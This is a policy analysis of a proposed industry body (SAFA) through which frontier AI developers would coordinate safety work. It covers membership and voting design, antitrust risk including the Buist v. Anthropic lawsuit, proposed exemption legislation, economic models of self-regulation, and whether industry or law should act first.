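Thresholds don't settle Gomez's objection, because Cohere might be exempt at first and later come under rules it had no part in writing. Whether it could change them would depend on the body's voting rules. Suppose the three founders admit five more developers, give each member one vote and require a two-thirds majority to change a rule. A change then needs six of the eight votes, so the founders can block it together. If a simple majority were enough, the five newcomers could rewrite the rules by themselves, and might choose limits that bound only the leaders. Adding three independent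 directors would leave neither group with a majority.

Fair voting does little to help a company that cannot join. When the NASD tried to exclude dealers with little capital, the SEC could overrule it, but SAFA would have no supervisor to strike down an unfair entry rule.

Open membership also conflicts with the need to discourage free-riding, because the benefits that attract members put outsiders at a disadvantage. If customers demanded a certificate that only members could get, more developers would join, but the certificate would also help founders who wanted to get rid of a competitor. SAFA could instead certify any developer that passed the audit, whether or not it was a member. This would address the concern about exclusion, but developers would have less reason to join and share the running costs, unless SAFA charged for the certificate.

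### When does cooperation become collusion?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to limit output is a classic example. If all the oil producers in a region agree to pump less, the price rises and they may earn more at their customers' expense.

AI developers compete partly by improving their models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly can leave customers worse off. Suppose two developers charge $20 a month, and each releases a new model every six months for fear of losing customers to the other. If they agree to release one a year, they can charge the same price and spend less on development. Customers then pay as much as before for a product that improves half as often, even if both companies want the extra time for safety work.

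Sharing threat data usually doesn't reduce this competition. If one developer warns another about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, each still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge.

A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, makes a similar distinction. The table shows how that distinction would apply to what a joint body might do.

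| Activity | Closest comparison | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing signs of an attack, incident reports or defences | Sharing information about cyber threats | Usually low |
| Agreeing on tests or auditors' qualifications | Technical standards in other industries | Depends on whether the standards shut out competitors or delay products |
| Agreeing on release dates, spending on training or the pace of progress | An agreement to limit output | High |

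Most of SAFA's reported functions fall in the first two rows. The capability thresholds OpenAI proposed in November would come closer to the third row if developers agreed on them among themselves.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price for a client's work. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, thought this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing greater safety against lost competition.

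### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paid subscribers throughout the country. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for an injunction and for damages of three times any loss they can prove.

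The plaintiffs complain that competitors decided together to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to the Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*. They also do not oppose companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

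The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

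This argument has weaknesses. Endorsing an essay may not be a promise to carry out its proposals, and OpenAI had confirmed work on a standards body but not on a joint limit on speed. The companies separately announced the clearest slowdowns, OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's postponed training. The plaintiffs would also have to show that their chatbots would have improved faster without the alleged agreement.

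The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports that on 14 November a judge in the same court allowed consumers to proceed with a claim that three memory chip manufacturers conspired to restrict supply. Those consumers can point to production cuts and to prices that rose 171.8% in a year, but the manufacturers say that each acted independently. By contrast, the AI subscribers can point to public support for a common plan but have less evidence that anyone carried it out. Cases like these can fail before trial. A court dismissed an earlier one against the same manufacturers, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2022.

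*Buist* was still at an early stage at the start of December. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other companies and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026) reports that the judge refused to separate it. That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

Even a weak case adds to the cost of founding a joint body. Under American antitrust law, each company in an illegal agreement can be liable for all the damage, so a founder could have to pay for what its partners did. The case also gives companies a reason to be less open, because the plaintiffs are using Amodei's public request for permission against him.

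### Exemption or guidance?

Koenig reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This goes further than the narrow waiver Amodei publicly requested. Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear that even limited protection would strengthen the largest developers.

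Antitrust officials from both parties' administrations have also been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that existing law leaves room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's post under Biden, said that AI companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law allows legitimate collaboration on safety.

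These officials are persuasive about threat data but less so about the pace of development. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If developers face an assurance problem, leaving each free to slow down alone doesn't solve it. But the officials could fairly reply that a government should set any limit on the pace, rather than the companies whose profits depend on it.

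Guidance from the agencies would be quicker than a new law. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical information, such as the signs of a known attack, but not prices, output or business plans. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance for AI safety. Developers can also ask it for a business-review letter, in which it says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's proposed plan. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a formal exemption, and several recommended guidance of this kind.

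Guidance lets companies know what the agencies will do, but it cannot stop subscribers from suing. If they sue, a judge may find the guidance persuasive. The 2014 statement also offers little help with an agreement on pace, because it did not cover output.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a statutory exemption, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let companies share information about risks such as the theft of American models by foreign adversaries, or distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action and prove that the exemption covered them. Price-fixing, boycotts and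 monopolization would remain illegal.

The bill may allow more than sharing. PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a legislative tracker's summary, states that companies could coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" to deal with defined security risks. Two developers might be able to hold back their models for a few weeks while they fixed a weakness that foreign hackers were exploiting. A general slowdown would be much harder to fit into an exemption for security threats. The ban on boycotts could also prevent members from cutting off a developer that stayed outside SAFA.

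Supporters argue that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. An article in Just Security points out that AI companies need to respond to security risks quickly and flexibly, which is a good reason not to make them wait for a letter about each new problem. Google endorsed the bill (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), partly because it expected the bill to help companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks, which is close to what SAFA would do.

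The sponsors introduced the bill in both chambers on 23 July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Senators had already negotiated a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Congress was still working on the defence bill in late November. If an exemption doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

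### Regulating themselves to avoid regulation

An industry may set up its own overseer to avoid a stricter one. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. People outside the industry then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes money and effort. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law should be. Companies can therefore prevent a law by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign isn't worth the trouble.

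Suppose, to simplify, that a campaign would certainly produce a law requiring 10 units of precautions, each worth 6 to the public and costing the companies 4. If the companies have already taken 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, worth 24 to the public. A campaign that costs 24 is then no longer worthwhile, so the companies stop at 6 units.

| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary precautions | Value to the public | Cost to companies (40 under the law) |
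|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 48 | 32 |
| 24 | 6 | 36 | 24 |
| 48 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 60 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forestalling a law isn't necessarily bad for the public. When a campaign for the law costs 24, the public gets 36 from the companies' voluntary precautions, the same as it would get from the law after paying for the campaign, and the companies save 16. Maxwell and colleagues likewise found conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the cost of political influence is included. But the companies' restraint depends on the threat of a law, so if campaigning becomes too expensive, they do nothing.

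Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Releases fell more where the threat was greater. This supports the theory, but places with many conservationists may also have had stricter local officials or customers who cared more about pollution.

The public in this example also knows how much the companies have done. Suppose instead that people believe the companies have taken 6 units of precautions when they have taken only 3, and that a campaign costs 24. The public doesn't campaign, and gets 18 instead of 36. Something similar may have happened with Responsible Care, which seemed to reassure investors without making members' plants cleaner than other companies' plants. SAFA would be more likely to mislead the public in this way if it published certificates without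 the test results behind them.

It's unclear whether SAFA's founders want to avoid a law. Their first plan gave the government a role in running the body, and Amodei has since argued for a law, so they may not simply want to keep the government out. But a company risks little by calling for laws that seem unlikely to pass, and in September Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). How hard the companies lobby for or against particular provisions would be better evidence.

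The threat of regulation has grown since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The Democrats will still be short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. If the theory is right, the prospect of a law should lead developers to accept a stronger joint body than they would have in September.

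A weak law can also block a stronger one. For three years, the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and generally leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). That would generally prevent developers from using a lenient federal rule to avoid stricter state laws.

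### Industry first or law first?

The developers could found SAFA now and hope that a law later supports it, or governments could require outside audits first and let auditing organisations develop afterwards.

| | Industry founds the body first | Law creates the duty first |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that agree to | Every developer the law covers |
| Who decides which auditors qualify | The developers they will inspect | A public official, in the FRONTIER Act |
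| What happens to a developer that fails | Whatever members have accepted | A legal penalty, if officials enforce it |
| Antitrust | A joint limit on pace is risky | Obeying a legal limit carries much less risk |
| When it can start | When the founders agree | When legislators act |

Starting with industry has practical advantages. Developers know more than most officials about how their models fail, and they don't have to wait for Congress. By the time legislators are ready, SAFA might have tests that work and auditors with experience. A law could then bring in the companies that stayed out. West Basin's water producers followed roughly this order.

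But the later law may never come. The water producers were already parties to a lawsuit when they negotiated their cuts, so they could expect a court to act if the negotiations failed. AI developers have no equivalent deadline. SAFA could also make a law less likely by reassuring legislators, or it could influence what the law says. If the founders' own tests became the legal standard, competitors would have to meet requirements they had not helped write.

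Amodei wants a law mainly because of the danger from outsiders. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory third-party testing in June, after Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of new models. The law he outlined in November would solve the problem of outsiders within the United States and spare companies from having to agree on a limit among themselves. The plaintiffs in *Buist* point out that no agency ordered the companies to slow down, an argument they could not make if regulators had done so.

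Some states have already started by imposing legal duties on developers. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first to require annual independent audits of frontier models. California's main frontier AI law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. A developer could still comply if nobody outside the company had checked its model, as long as it disclosed that.

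A duty to hire an auditor does not settle who is qualified or how strict the audit should be. The FRONTIER Act would create a senior post in the Commerce Department with authority to license auditors. An auditor that could lose a public licence has more reason to be strict than one that answers only to the industry, though it may still hope that the developer will hire it again. SAFA would let the developers set the qualifications, so they could favour lenient auditors. An official could adopt SAFA's technical standards but keep the power to reject them, as the SEC did with the NASD's rules.

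Penalties would matter as well. An early draft of the federal legislation included fines of up to $1 million a day, or at most $365 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of the $517 billion in computing agreements attributed to Anthropic, so a developer might treat such a fine as a business expense. It would be much harder to ignore the commerce secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act to suspend or restrict a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

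NetChoice, an industry group that represents technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that mandatory audits could put trade secrets at risk (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety group, replied that going without independent auditors would be riskier. SAFA's auditors would need to see much the same secrets, so NetChoice's objection is a reason to control what auditors may disclose, whoever appoints them.

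A legal duty can also take effect before anyone can carry it out. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The pause would keep developers from moving ahead before the rules exist, but opponents could prolong it by refusing to fund or staff the department. Without a pause, developers might spend years trying to comply with a duty that nobody had defined.

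Laws take time to pass, too. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that a combined package of AI bills might be ready for a vote in December. But Trahan was still revising her outline in late November. SAFA might not start until 2027 either, so both sequences are slow compared with the 18-month race in the scenario that Gan used.

Neither sequence deals fully with developers abroad. American law can set conditions for a foreign company that sells AI in the United States, but it can't stop that company from training a dangerous model at home or publishing the weights. A private body could in principle admit foreign members without waiting for a treaty, but Amodei proposed common standards only among developers in democratic countries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that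 China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper has an obvious interest in attacking an American plan, but Gomez made much the same complaint from Canada.

The Banks–Schiff bill would be an awkward basis for a body with Chinese members, because it is partly meant to help American companies stop foreign competitors from copying their models. A law that limited American developers would be more useful, because the United States could offer to keep or tighten those limits if China adopted similar ones. SAFA could not make that offer on the government's behalf.
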